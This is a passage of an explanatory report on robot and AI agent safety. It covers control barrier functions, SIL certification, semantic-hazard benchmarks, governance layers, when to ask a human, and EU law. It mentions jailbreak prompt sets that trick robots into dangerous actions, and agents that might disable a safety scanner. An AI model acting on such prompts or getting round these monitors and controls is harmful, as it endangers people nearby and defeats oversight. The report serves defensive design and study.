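Full braking at the last moment is safe but unpleasant, especially if the cart is carrying soup. A control barrier function gives a smoother result. This is a formula, h, that is positive when the machine is safe and falls to zero at the edge of safety. For the cart, it comes from squaring the speed limit:

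h = 2ad − v²

The filter then limits how quickly h may fall. It requires the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, where α is a number that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative. If u is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, the requirement works out as:

u ≤ αh / 2v − a

In this example, the same cart is 1 metre from the wall and α is 2 per second. At 1 metre a second, h is 3 and the cart may still accelerate by up to 1 metre a second squared. At 1.5 metres a second, h is 1.75 and the cart must brake at 0.83 metres a second squared or harder. At 2 metres a second, h is zero and the cart must brake at its full rate of 2 metres a second squared. If the planner commands a constant speed of 1.5 metres a second, the filter replaces that command with the closest permitted one, which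 is braking at 0.83 metres a second squared.

The same method works for other machines and can handle several limits at once. A designer can write one function for a robot arm's distance from a person and another for the tilt of a loaded forklift. The filter then searches for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies both.

Finding a suitable function is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for calculating safe states in advance don't scale well to complicated machines, and may produce a safe region much smaller than the true one. A robot kept within that smaller region couldn't make many safe movements. Engineers can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation, as the F-16 system does when it compares its predicted path with a map of the terrain. But such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

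A mathematical guarantee also applies only to the model of the machine. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 metre a second squared, the true speed limit 1 metre from an obstacle is 1.4 metres a second, and a monitor that still uses a limit of 2 will allow speeds at which the cart can't stop in time. The same happens if the scanner doesn't detect a glass door and the monitor uses the distance to the wall behind it. To reduce this risk, *Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a learned component and a safety component interpret the surroundings together.

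### Why a large neural network is hard to certify

Engineers use functional safety standards to decide how dependable a monitor or an emergency stop must be. Feng and colleagues describe the method as identifying what could go wrong, then assigning each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the basic standard, has four levels, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures for functions in frequent or continuous use. The last column below shows how long a developer would have to run a single machine without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence.

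| Level | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | About 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | About 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | About 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | About 34,000 years |

A company with 1,000 robots running day and night could collect the operating hours needed for SIL 3 in about three and a half years. But the hours would count only if the conditions matched those at the customer's site, and the company would have to start again with each new version of the model.

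Engineers avoid this for ordinary safety functions because they have other evidence. They know how often a relay fails. For software, they write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result. They can trace little in a large neural network, because nobody can identify the part that carries out a requirement such as "detect a kneeling person". A network that has recognised thousands of kneeling people may still miss one in an unusual coat. If it does, it will probably miss that person every time, because the mistake comes from training rather than a random fault.

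Three copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistake, so having them vote doesn't solve the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore recommends combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still not feasible, and recommends Simplex as a practical complement to testing and partial proofs.

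Standards are only starting to cover the problem. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI, but it is a technical report, which doesn't set requirements. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow. The chip maker NVIDIA, which says it convenes the work, calls it "an emerging standard". A buyer whose supplier claims to follow TS 22440 should therefore ask which draft or edition the supplier means.

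Vendors are putting learned and certified components side by side. NVIDIA's computer for robots, IGX Thor, runs AI models on its main processors and has a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the rest. One version of the software also runs AI applications in one virtual machine and safety-critical functions in another, under an operating system with a long history in certified products. The safety functions should then keep running if the AI software crashes. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

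NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", which means that a manufacturer can use it as part of a SIL 3 function. It doesn't mean that a robot containing the chip meets SIL 3, or that a neural network running beside it does. Readers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see NVIDIA's note on using the platform for safety, so outsiders can't easily check how much the learned parts contribute to safety.

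Google's robots use a similar layered approach. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the models assess safety before acting and trigger low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. This is adequate only if those systems also act on their own, because a model that fails to detect a person won't trigger them. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a deployer still needs a certified scanner.

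### Hazards that depend on meaning

A kitchen robot could put a leaking bottle of bleach beside a bag of salad without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance, because the hazard comes from what the two objects are. Preventing it requires a component that can recognise both objects and work out why they should be kept apart, so the deployer has to rely on instructions again.

One approach is to give the model a written constitution, a list of rules to consult before acting. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the famous example, but they are too abstract to settle practical questions such as where to put bleach. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from particular cases. An AI model generates undesirable situations, writes rules that would prevent them and summarises the rules. Further automatic amendments tend to make the rules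 more general. The paper also introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests for whether AI models recognise hazards like these.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues expanded the tests into ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). Their examples of common sense include knowing that a box may be too heavy to lift and that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model understands how likely and how severe an injury would be. Another tests whether it keeps to the limits of a particular robot, such as the load its arm can carry, and a third tests whether it spots danger developing in a video. The scenarios are based on real injury reports, which is a strength, but Google's own models helped write them, so they may omit hazards that those models miss.

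*ARC* found that the major models it tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. All three of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Later tests measure what a model does rather than what it knows. Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to measure, among other things, whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public set of prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous, followed in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, citing Ars Technica, reports 1,500 prompts and a safety rate of 98.8% with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, against 73.5% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. But kv.by's *Google анонсировала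 ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82% for the same two models.

Both outlets report a large improvement using figures from Google, but it isn't clear why the figures differ. Even the better result would leave seven or eight successful attacks in 1,500 attempts. That might be tolerable for a robot that folds towels, but not for one that handles knives, because an attacker who fails once can try again with different words.

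kv.by also reports that the share of tasks completed safely rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting figures, it is hard to know what to make of this. A 43% rise could take the rate from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to 93%, and neither would be good enough to replace a safety scanner. UA.News adds that the new model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

Results from outside Google are less reassuring, though the press reports of them are indirect. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, citing the British newspaper Metro, reports that robots in earlier tests by Robocurve exceeded an accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. They did so 88% of the time when the researchers degraded the camera images. If those figures hold up, a smeared camera lens could undo much of what a model has learned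 about danger, but it would not affect a separate laser scanner.

Deployers can sometimes restrict a robot's access to a hazard so that it doesn't have to recognise the danger itself. If bleach stays in a cupboard that the robot can't open, the robot doesn't need to know that bleach is harmful. A shop could give every product a barcode and a storage class, and use a simple program to block the robot from putting cleaning products on a food shelf. These measures work only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and they fail if someone pours bleach into a lemonade bottle. For other hazards, the robot's judgement may be the only safeguard, which is a good reason to keep the robot away from the most dangerous objects.

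### Supervising a whole job by software

Some researchers want to put a layer of software between the planner and the machine to check the job as it proceeds, because a safety scanner can't detect what job a robot is doing and a written constitution can't stop a motor. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, every skill, such as grasping an object, has a record of the permissions it needs, its level of risk and how to undo it. The planner can only request a skill. The governance layer then accepts, modifies or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. In a room with people, for example, it may allow a grasp but reduce the force and speed.

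The layer keeps watching after the skill starts. If someone walks in, it can pause the robot, and if the grip slips, it can start a recovery routine. It also records who or what made each decision. Qin and colleagues tested the design in a simulated environment with a robot arm on a mobile base, in 1,000 randomised trials per method and task:

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during the job | Successful recoveries |
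|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Rules checked only before each task | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The table supports monitoring the robot during a job as well as checking its actions beforehand. The rules blocked the same share of unauthorised actions with or without monitoring, but they could not cover a person who arrived after the job had started. The robot continued unsafely after every violation when there was no governance, compared with 22.2% of violations under the full layer.

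The 61.3% detection rate is much weaker evidence about real robots. The simulation detected violations with a probability that the researchers had set in advance for each type of environment, without any camera or force sensor having to recognise them, so the result largely reflects those settings. To address this objection, the researchers varied the setting, and detection rose from zero at the lowest sensitivity to 96.4% at the highest. This confirms that more sensitive monitoring catches more violations, but it does not show how sensitive a real monitor could be before false alarms made it unusable.

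The watcher did worst at detecting people who came too close, catching them only 24.8% of the time. Qin and colleagues explain that it was designed to ignore people except in environments marked as shared with humans. A setting like this can defeat the safeguard, because people do walk into places where nobody expects them. Person detection belongs in a certified safety function that is always on, and the governance layer can then decide matters such as whether the robot may resume.

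Other results are also probably better than the layer would achieve in practice. It never refused a legitimate request, but every action in the simulation was clearly either permitted or forbidden. It blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval, but the approvals were random signals rather than decisions made by people. The checks took less than a millionth of a second, though the researchers expect ordinary robot software to add 100 to 500 millionths. That is fast enough for approving a grasp, but they advise against putting the layer inside the fastest control loops. They also acknowledge that it doesn't suit a model that turns images directly into movements, because there is no separate request to inspect. They have yet to test the layer on physical robots.

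Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a wider set of tests, on the grounds that a robot can complete its task while breaking the rules. The benchmark covers seven things:

- use of skills without authorisation
- behaviour when conditions drift
- recovery from failure
- whether rules still work at a new site
- safety after software upgrades
- how quickly a person can take over
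- completeness of the records

The upgrade test is especially relevant to AI agents. A new grasping skill might do better on average but need more room, so a sequence of movements that was safe before the upgrade could now hit a shelf. The same research group developed the benchmark and the governance layer, and it says the underlying designs have not completed peer review. Tests by other groups would therefore be stronger evidence.

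The governance layer can also crash. Qin and colleagues make the robot halt when this happens, and admit that halting may cause harm. Halting suits the hospital robot, which can park, but not an agent that controls a large building's cooling. A better design for the cooling system would keep the pumps running under the fixed program that controlled them before the agent was installed. The local controller would reject any setting outside its own limits, even one that the agent's software had approved, and the operator would have a switch to return control to the fixed program at any time.

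## Which decisions should be left to a person?

A monitor can block an action that engineers know to be dangerous, but many actions are safe in some circumstances and harmful in others. Suppose an agent runs the pumps and valves of a small brewery. Opening the valve under a tank is routine when the beer is ready for bottling. The same command wastes the whole batch if the pipe leads to the drain, and it could kill a worker if it sends hot cleaning fluid into a tank while they are inside. An agent that asked the brewer about every valve would save her little work, so the brewery has to choose which decisions she should keep.

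| Criterion | Favours leaving it to the agent | Favours asking the brewer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Bottle caps might arrive late | Hot fluid might reach a worker |
| Reversibility | The supplier will cancel the order free of charge | Beer goes down the drain |
| Novelty | The 500th transfer between the same two tanks | The first transfer after a plumber has moved the pipes |
| Ease of checking | Only a long calculation could show whether the setting is right | She can trace the route on a diagram in a minute |
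| Time available | A pump will burn out in seconds | The transfer is planned for tomorrow |
| What the person knows | She sees the same readings as the agent | She knows that a colleague is inside a tank |

An agent may not notice that a situation is new. The valve readings are the same after the plumber's visit as before, so the brewery should require the brewer to approve the first few transfers after the visit.

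Decisions left to a person should be ones that person can check, even though people tend to want a human to make the hard decisions. A brewer who can't tell a good setting from a bad one will simply approve whatever the agent proposes. If a decision is both dangerous and impossible to check, it is better to leave it to neither the brewer nor the agent and keep that part of the plant on a fixed program.

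Companies already sort decisions this way for office software. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes how the automation company Dayos scored its IT support requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. A brewery shouldn't expect the same proportions, because a bottling mistake is much harder to undo than a mistaken password reset.

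### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule combines most of these criteria. Approval is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > c + w

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and w is the loss from waiting. L is higher for severe and irreversible mistakes, and p is higher in novel situations. d is higher when the reviewer can check the action easily or knows something the agent doesn't.

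Suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the brewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $15 including the delay. If a mistake would waste $20,000 of beer, a review saves an average of $100 (0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000), so the agent should ask. For a $500 order of bottle caps, a review saves an average of only $2.50. A review is worth its cost only when a mistake would lose more than $3,000.

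The result depends heavily on d. Even for the $20,000 batch, a review costs more than it saves if the brewer catches fewer than 7.5% of mistakes, which could happen if she approves 200 requests a day without reading them. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that operators who must sign off every reorder and schedule change start to approve by reflex. He co-founded a company that sells software to manufacturers, and this is his opinion, not a measurement. If he is right, an unnecessary question about bottle caps wastes $15 and also makes the brewer less careful about the tanks.

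Waiting for a person to answer is often less of a drawback than it looks, because the agent can do other work in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack information that the person has and that old records may also contain. The model applies separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time taken to answer, and for the delay. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, so that the answer can arrive while it works.

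The same model can help an agent decide when to stop searching and ask the person. Suppose there is a 60% chance that past orders reveal which malt the brewer prefers, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, which is reasonable for a question about her taste in malt but less so for one about whether a tank is empty.

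### What the rule leaves out

The brewer can also reject a correct action. If she rejects a fraction f of correct proposals, and each wrong rejection costs G, the right-hand side of the rule grows by (1 − p) × f × G. When the possible loss is $5,000, a review is worth $25 and costs $15. If she wrongly rejects 2% of correct proposals, and each rejection costs $1,000 in missed deliveries, the cost of the review rises by about $20 to about $35, which is more than the review is worth.

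The calculation also depends on whose losses the deployer counts. A brewery that spills cleaning fluid into a stream may pay little of the cost of the damage, so an estimate of L based only on its own accounts would be too low.

This calculation doesn't work for some harms. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and the brewery values a life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10, so a review that catches half of the mistakes is worth $5 and fails the test. Yet an agent that took this action 1,000 times a day would kill someone about every three years on average. The rule only compares asking the brewer with letting the agent act without review, but the right safeguard is probably a lock that keeps the valve shut while the tank's hatch is open.

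*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies two tests to software agents that act on stored information. The expected loss must be low, and the chance of a loss above a set size must stay below a separate limit. In a brewery, an action that fails the second test usually needs a physical safeguard, because a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes only halves the risk.

An agent should establish that it has permission to act before it weighs whether acting is worthwhile. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares staying silent, asking, assisting and acting by their net benefit, but it rules out acting on the outside world when the agent doesn't know whether it has authority. The agent may still ask for permission.

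Finally, the agent is a poor choice to estimate p because it would be judging its own chance of being wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, advises that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does use the agent's confidence. Its rule is that an agent asks a person when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. This is safe as long as high confidence never removes a review that would otherwise be required.

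However, the irreversibility trigger is too broad for physical work and should apply only when the loss would also be large. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so on a strict reading the brewer would have to approve every box of bottle caps. A strict reading would also require a robot that slices bread to ask before each slice.

### When the answer comes too late

Approval can prevent harm only if the whole exchange finishes first:

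time to notice + time to understand + time to answer + time for the machine to act < time until harm

Suppose the pressure in a tank is 2 bar below its limit and rising by 0.2 bar a second, so it will reach the limit in 10 seconds. The agent asks the brewer whether to open a valve. She takes 5 seconds to notice the message, 20 to work out what is happening and 5 to reply. By then the pressure is 4 bar above the limit. If she were twice as fast, it would still be 1 bar above. In terms of the rule, d is zero because she can't prevent the loss, and w includes the loss.

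An agent that needs a person's approval also needs a default for when nobody answers. IMDA advises denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This is right when a brewery's agent wants to open a valve to start bottling early, since the brewery loses an hour, but wrong when the agent wants to relieve pressure in a tank that may burst. IMDA's framework covers software agents, for which doing nothing is usually safe. For a physical agent, an engineer has to choose a separate default for each kind of request beforehand. The best default for the tank is a mechanical relief valve that opens without a person's approval or a command from the agent.

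### Deciding earlier

People can still control fast actions by making decisions in advance. The brewer can decide whether the agent should manage pressure, and on which tanks. She and an engineer can then set how far it may open each valve and which readings should make it stop and hand over to the fixed controller. They can spend a day on these decisions, with the drawings in front of them, instead of 10 seconds.

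Setting limits in advance is also cheaper than having a person approve each valve opening. If an engineer spends eight hours on the limits at $100 an hour, and the agent then opens the valve 2,000 times a year, the limits cost $800, or 40 cents per opening in the first year. Individual approvals at $15 each would cost $30,000.

One of IMDA's case studies describes the same approach in payroll. Before each monthly run at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Separate hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director makes one decision a month and doesn't have to watch the payments.

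Because the limits are set in advance, a mistake in them repeats and could spoil 2,000 batches, whereas a bad approval spoils only one. A second engineer should therefore check the limits, and the brewery should review them whenever the pipes, the product or the AI model changes.

A decision made in advance also can't account for facts that emerge later, such as a worker climbing into a tank. Sending the agent a message isn't enough to protect her, because the agent may misread it. She needs to be able to set a limit that no software can override, such as by padlocking the valve shut while she is inside.

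Somebody must also plan for what happens when an agent is stopped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves deployers to set the thresholds for intervention according to their own risks. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. For example, a brewery that stops its agent halfway through a transfer needs a plan for the beer left in the pipes.

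### Official advice for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies similar reasoning to power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the guidance in December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes.

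The guidance places AI according to the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into levels, from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
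| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the physical process, while language models work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This is common practice, not a prohibition, but CISA and its partners add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can be unreliable and invent information.

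The brewery agent doesn't fit this scheme, because it both orders malt at level 4 and opens valves at levels 0 and 1. To follow the advice, the brewery would split the job. A language model in the office could draft tomorrow's transfers from exported data, the brewer could approve the plan, and an ordinary controller could carry it out within fixed limits. The agencies also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, which then needs no standing connection into the plant.

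The guidance tells operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. It doesn't forbid such control, and the agencies accept that some AI will control equipment directly. They also warn that problems can then escalate before operators become aware of them. This is the difficulty with the pressurised tank, where a human in the loop can't be enough on its own.

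CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required standard of performance or safety. In the brewery, the fixed controller might take over whenever two pressure sensors disagree by more than 0.3 bar. Such a threshold needs no human response, so it is more useful than approval in a fast emergency. Returning to manual control is less dependable because, the agencies warn, staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand.

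The guidance gives no figures for how quickly an operator must be able to respond, so each site has to work this out. Its example, an AI system that predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, is an easy case because an engineer has weeks to check the prediction and ignore it if it looks wrong.

The announcement by NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the partners, lists six main measures, including a human in the loop for critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms that limit the damage when something goes wrong. The advice is voluntary and doesn't override existing requirements, so no regulator has checked a supplier's claim to follow it.

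### Sorting six actions

A deployer can put these ideas into practice by sorting actions into four groups: act, act and report, ask first, and never.

| Action | Group | Main reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forklift brakes for a person in the aisle | Act | Nobody could answer in time, and a needless stop costs seconds | A load that would topple under hard braking calls for a lower speed beforehand |
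| A shop agent reorders crisps within its daily budget | Act and report | The loss is small and the manager can cancel | Ask first for a new supplier or an unusual quantity |
| A brewery agent opens a cooling valve within its approved range | Act and report | An engineer has already made the decision | Ask first outside the range |
| A cleaning robot enters an occupied hotel room | Ask first | The guest knows whether it is a good moment, and waiting is cheap | Act if staff have marked the room as empty |
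| A factory agent restarts a conveyor after a jam | Ask first | Someone may have reached in to clear it | Nothing, unless a certified safety system can confirm that everyone is clear |
| Any agent switches off a safety scanner to finish a job | Never | The scanner exists for the cases the agent gets wrong | Nothing; a technician does it with the machine shut down |

The four groups classify actions under stated conditions. Without those conditions, "open a valve" could belong to any of them.

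In "act and report", the report has to arrive while someone can still do something about the action. Dayos audits a sample of its automated requests every two weeks, which works because those actions are reversible, but two weeks is too late for a shop that has ordered 400 boxes of crisps.

An agent that has to ask first must also ask the right person. The hotel manager can approve a cleaning schedule, but only the guest knows that she is in the bath. If she doesn't answer the door, the robot should stay out, since she may be asleep. The form of approval should suit the decision. IMDA notes that a yes or no is enough for simple actions, but that it may be better to let a person edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out.

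"Never" means the agent can't take the action even with approval. Otherwise a tired supervisor, or somebody impersonating one, could remove the protection with one click.

The order in which the software checks the groups matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies the prohibitions first, then the automatic permissions, and sends every other action to a person. A person therefore decides on any unlisted action, which is the right default except in an emergency.

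### Should robots only observe?

A stricter principle would leave almost every decision to people. An article in Observer sums it up as "robots observe, humans decide" and presents it as how security robots are used around the world. Robot dogs that patrol American data centres look for anomalies and leave the response to staff. In tests by Nottinghamshire police in the UK, a robot dog enters a siege first to assess conditions, and officers make all decisions about force.

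A police robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at 3 a.m. may not be able to tell from its camera whether the person is drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault. Each calls for a different response, and a wrong guess could start a fight or violate someone's rights. This is the article's best argument, and a strong one, for leaving force, arrest and accusation to people, who can ask questions and be held accountable for the outcome.

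As a general principle, it goes too far, even for the robots in the article. Dubai's patrol robot constantly decides where to move as it steers itself through crowds, and another robot directs traffic at a busy junction in Wuhu, China. The robot on the pavement also has useful options. It could stop, switch on a light and call for help, which would be reasonable whether the person is drunk, unconscious or injured.

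Requiring a human decision in an emergency can lead to an accident if the person is unable to respond. When a student pilot passed out in his F-16, an automatic system saved him because its designers had decided years earlier that it should take control in such a situation. But machines can also respond wrongly in an emergency, as a driverless taxi did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

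Letting an AI agent act on its own in an emergency is easiest to defend when harm would occur before a person could intervene, engineers have tested that particular action, and a false alarm would do little damage. If a warehouse robot detects smoke from a battery charger, it should cut the charger's power and sound the alarm. It should not flood the room with carbon dioxide, because the gas could suffocate anyone still inside. That decision should be left to the building's certified fire system and the people responsible for it.

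## What does the law require, and who is liable for harm?

Safety regulation sets the conditions that a machine and its deployer must meet. Liability law determines who pays if the machine injures someone anyway. It also gives the deployer a reason to consider other people's losses when deciding which actions its agent may take without human approval.

The European Union has unusually detailed rules for AI in machines, but it changed them in 2026. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone those duties and move most robots to a different regulation. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, so older commentary is often wrong about the dates and the duties.

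### What the AI Act requires of makers and deployers

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine), ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. A button that simply cuts the power to a walking robot would probably not meet this last requirement.

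Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the place where it works, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The maker can build oversight measures into the machine, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article comes closest to requiring approval of each action in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border control.

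The word "effectively" still rules out some designs, such as one that relies on a supervisor who couldn't react in time.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which must follow the maker's instructions. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the deployer must also make sure the people who oversee the system have competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the easiest of these to give in name only. For example, a night guard who can press the stop button but expects a reprimand for halting the line has little authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before they start using such a system in the workplace.

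### When a robot counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product test in Article 6(1) has two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed the first condition, so AI that serves only to optimise performance, save labour or add convenience is no longer a safety component. But AI whose failure would endanger people is a safety component, so a maker can't avoid the rules by calling a person detector a convenience feature.

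If a forklift has an AI planner and a separate certified scanner that stops the forklift whenever someone is in the way, the maker can argue that a bad plan only wastes time. That argument is much weaker if the planner also decides when the forklift may speed up near people.

The use test relies on a list in Annex III. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that guards against overpressure at a waterworks could therefore be high-risk, while the same agent in a brewery might not be. The list also includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. This could cover an agent with no body that runs a shop by text message, if it gave the heaviest crates to the employee it rated fastest.

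For most robots, the AI Act no longer applies these duties directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where high-risk AI must meet the Act's own requirements, to Section B, where only a few provisions apply, and Articles 14 and 26 aren't among them. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machine safety, that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, the other design requirements, and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

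Article 26 is not on that list, so although makers of high-risk machinery should still have to design for human oversight, their customers may have no duty under the AI Act to provide a competent supervisor. EU workplace law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to provide safe equipment and train people to use it. But it mainly protects workers rather than visitors, whom a robot could also hit.

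The change benefits makers, who should in principle avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the change, arguing that machinery law wasn't designed for harms such as those from AI systems that set the pace of work or monitor workers. Annex III still covers some of these systems, but not a robot that sets a punishing pace for everyone without assessing anyone's behaviour or traits.

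The AI Act's machinery exemption doesn't extend to AI in medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) by the international law firm Sidley. A hospital's surgical robot could therefore fall fully under the AI Act, while its linen robot falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What begins to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the new Product Liability Directive | A robot sold after this date injures a visitor |
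| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A new warehouse forklift |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | An agent that protects a waterworks from overpressure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk products in Section A, and the latest date for AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | A surgical robot, and a robot that relies on a neural network to detect people |

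An article on the legal site Mondaq still gives August 2027 for AI safety components in machinery, which was the date before the amendment.

Products already on sale get further relief. For example, if a maker lawfully sells one surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new AI Act duties. A significant design change ends this exemption, so it may not last long for a product whose AI model changes every few months.

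### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek, stresses that the regulation's starting date of 20 January 2027 hasn't changed. Some of the regulation's requirements already cover machines that learn or act autonomously, and the Commission may add more.

The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. This gives legal force to something like an operational design domain, which is a problem for makers who advertise a robot as able to do anything. The machine must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

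Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and warns of dangerous situations that need attention. The supervisor may use it to stop or start the machine or send it to a safe position, but not to steer it around the warehouse. The machine must not operate unless the function is active. This is close to having a human on the loop, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously.

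An outside body must assess safety functions that depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this phrase covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory, and a cautious maker would assume it might. The answer also affects whether the robot is high-risk under the AI Act, because a mandatory outside assessment is the second condition for that status. A linen robot that relies on an ordinary certified scanner to protect people would probably avoid high-risk status, but one that relies on a neural network might not.

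Official technical standards are also incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until they are complete, manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards and should take account of the state of science and technology to limit their liability. Under the Omnibus, until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, once they exist.

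### Cars without drivers and drones without pilots

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without such monitoring, so a car that still needs a safety driver doesn't qualify.

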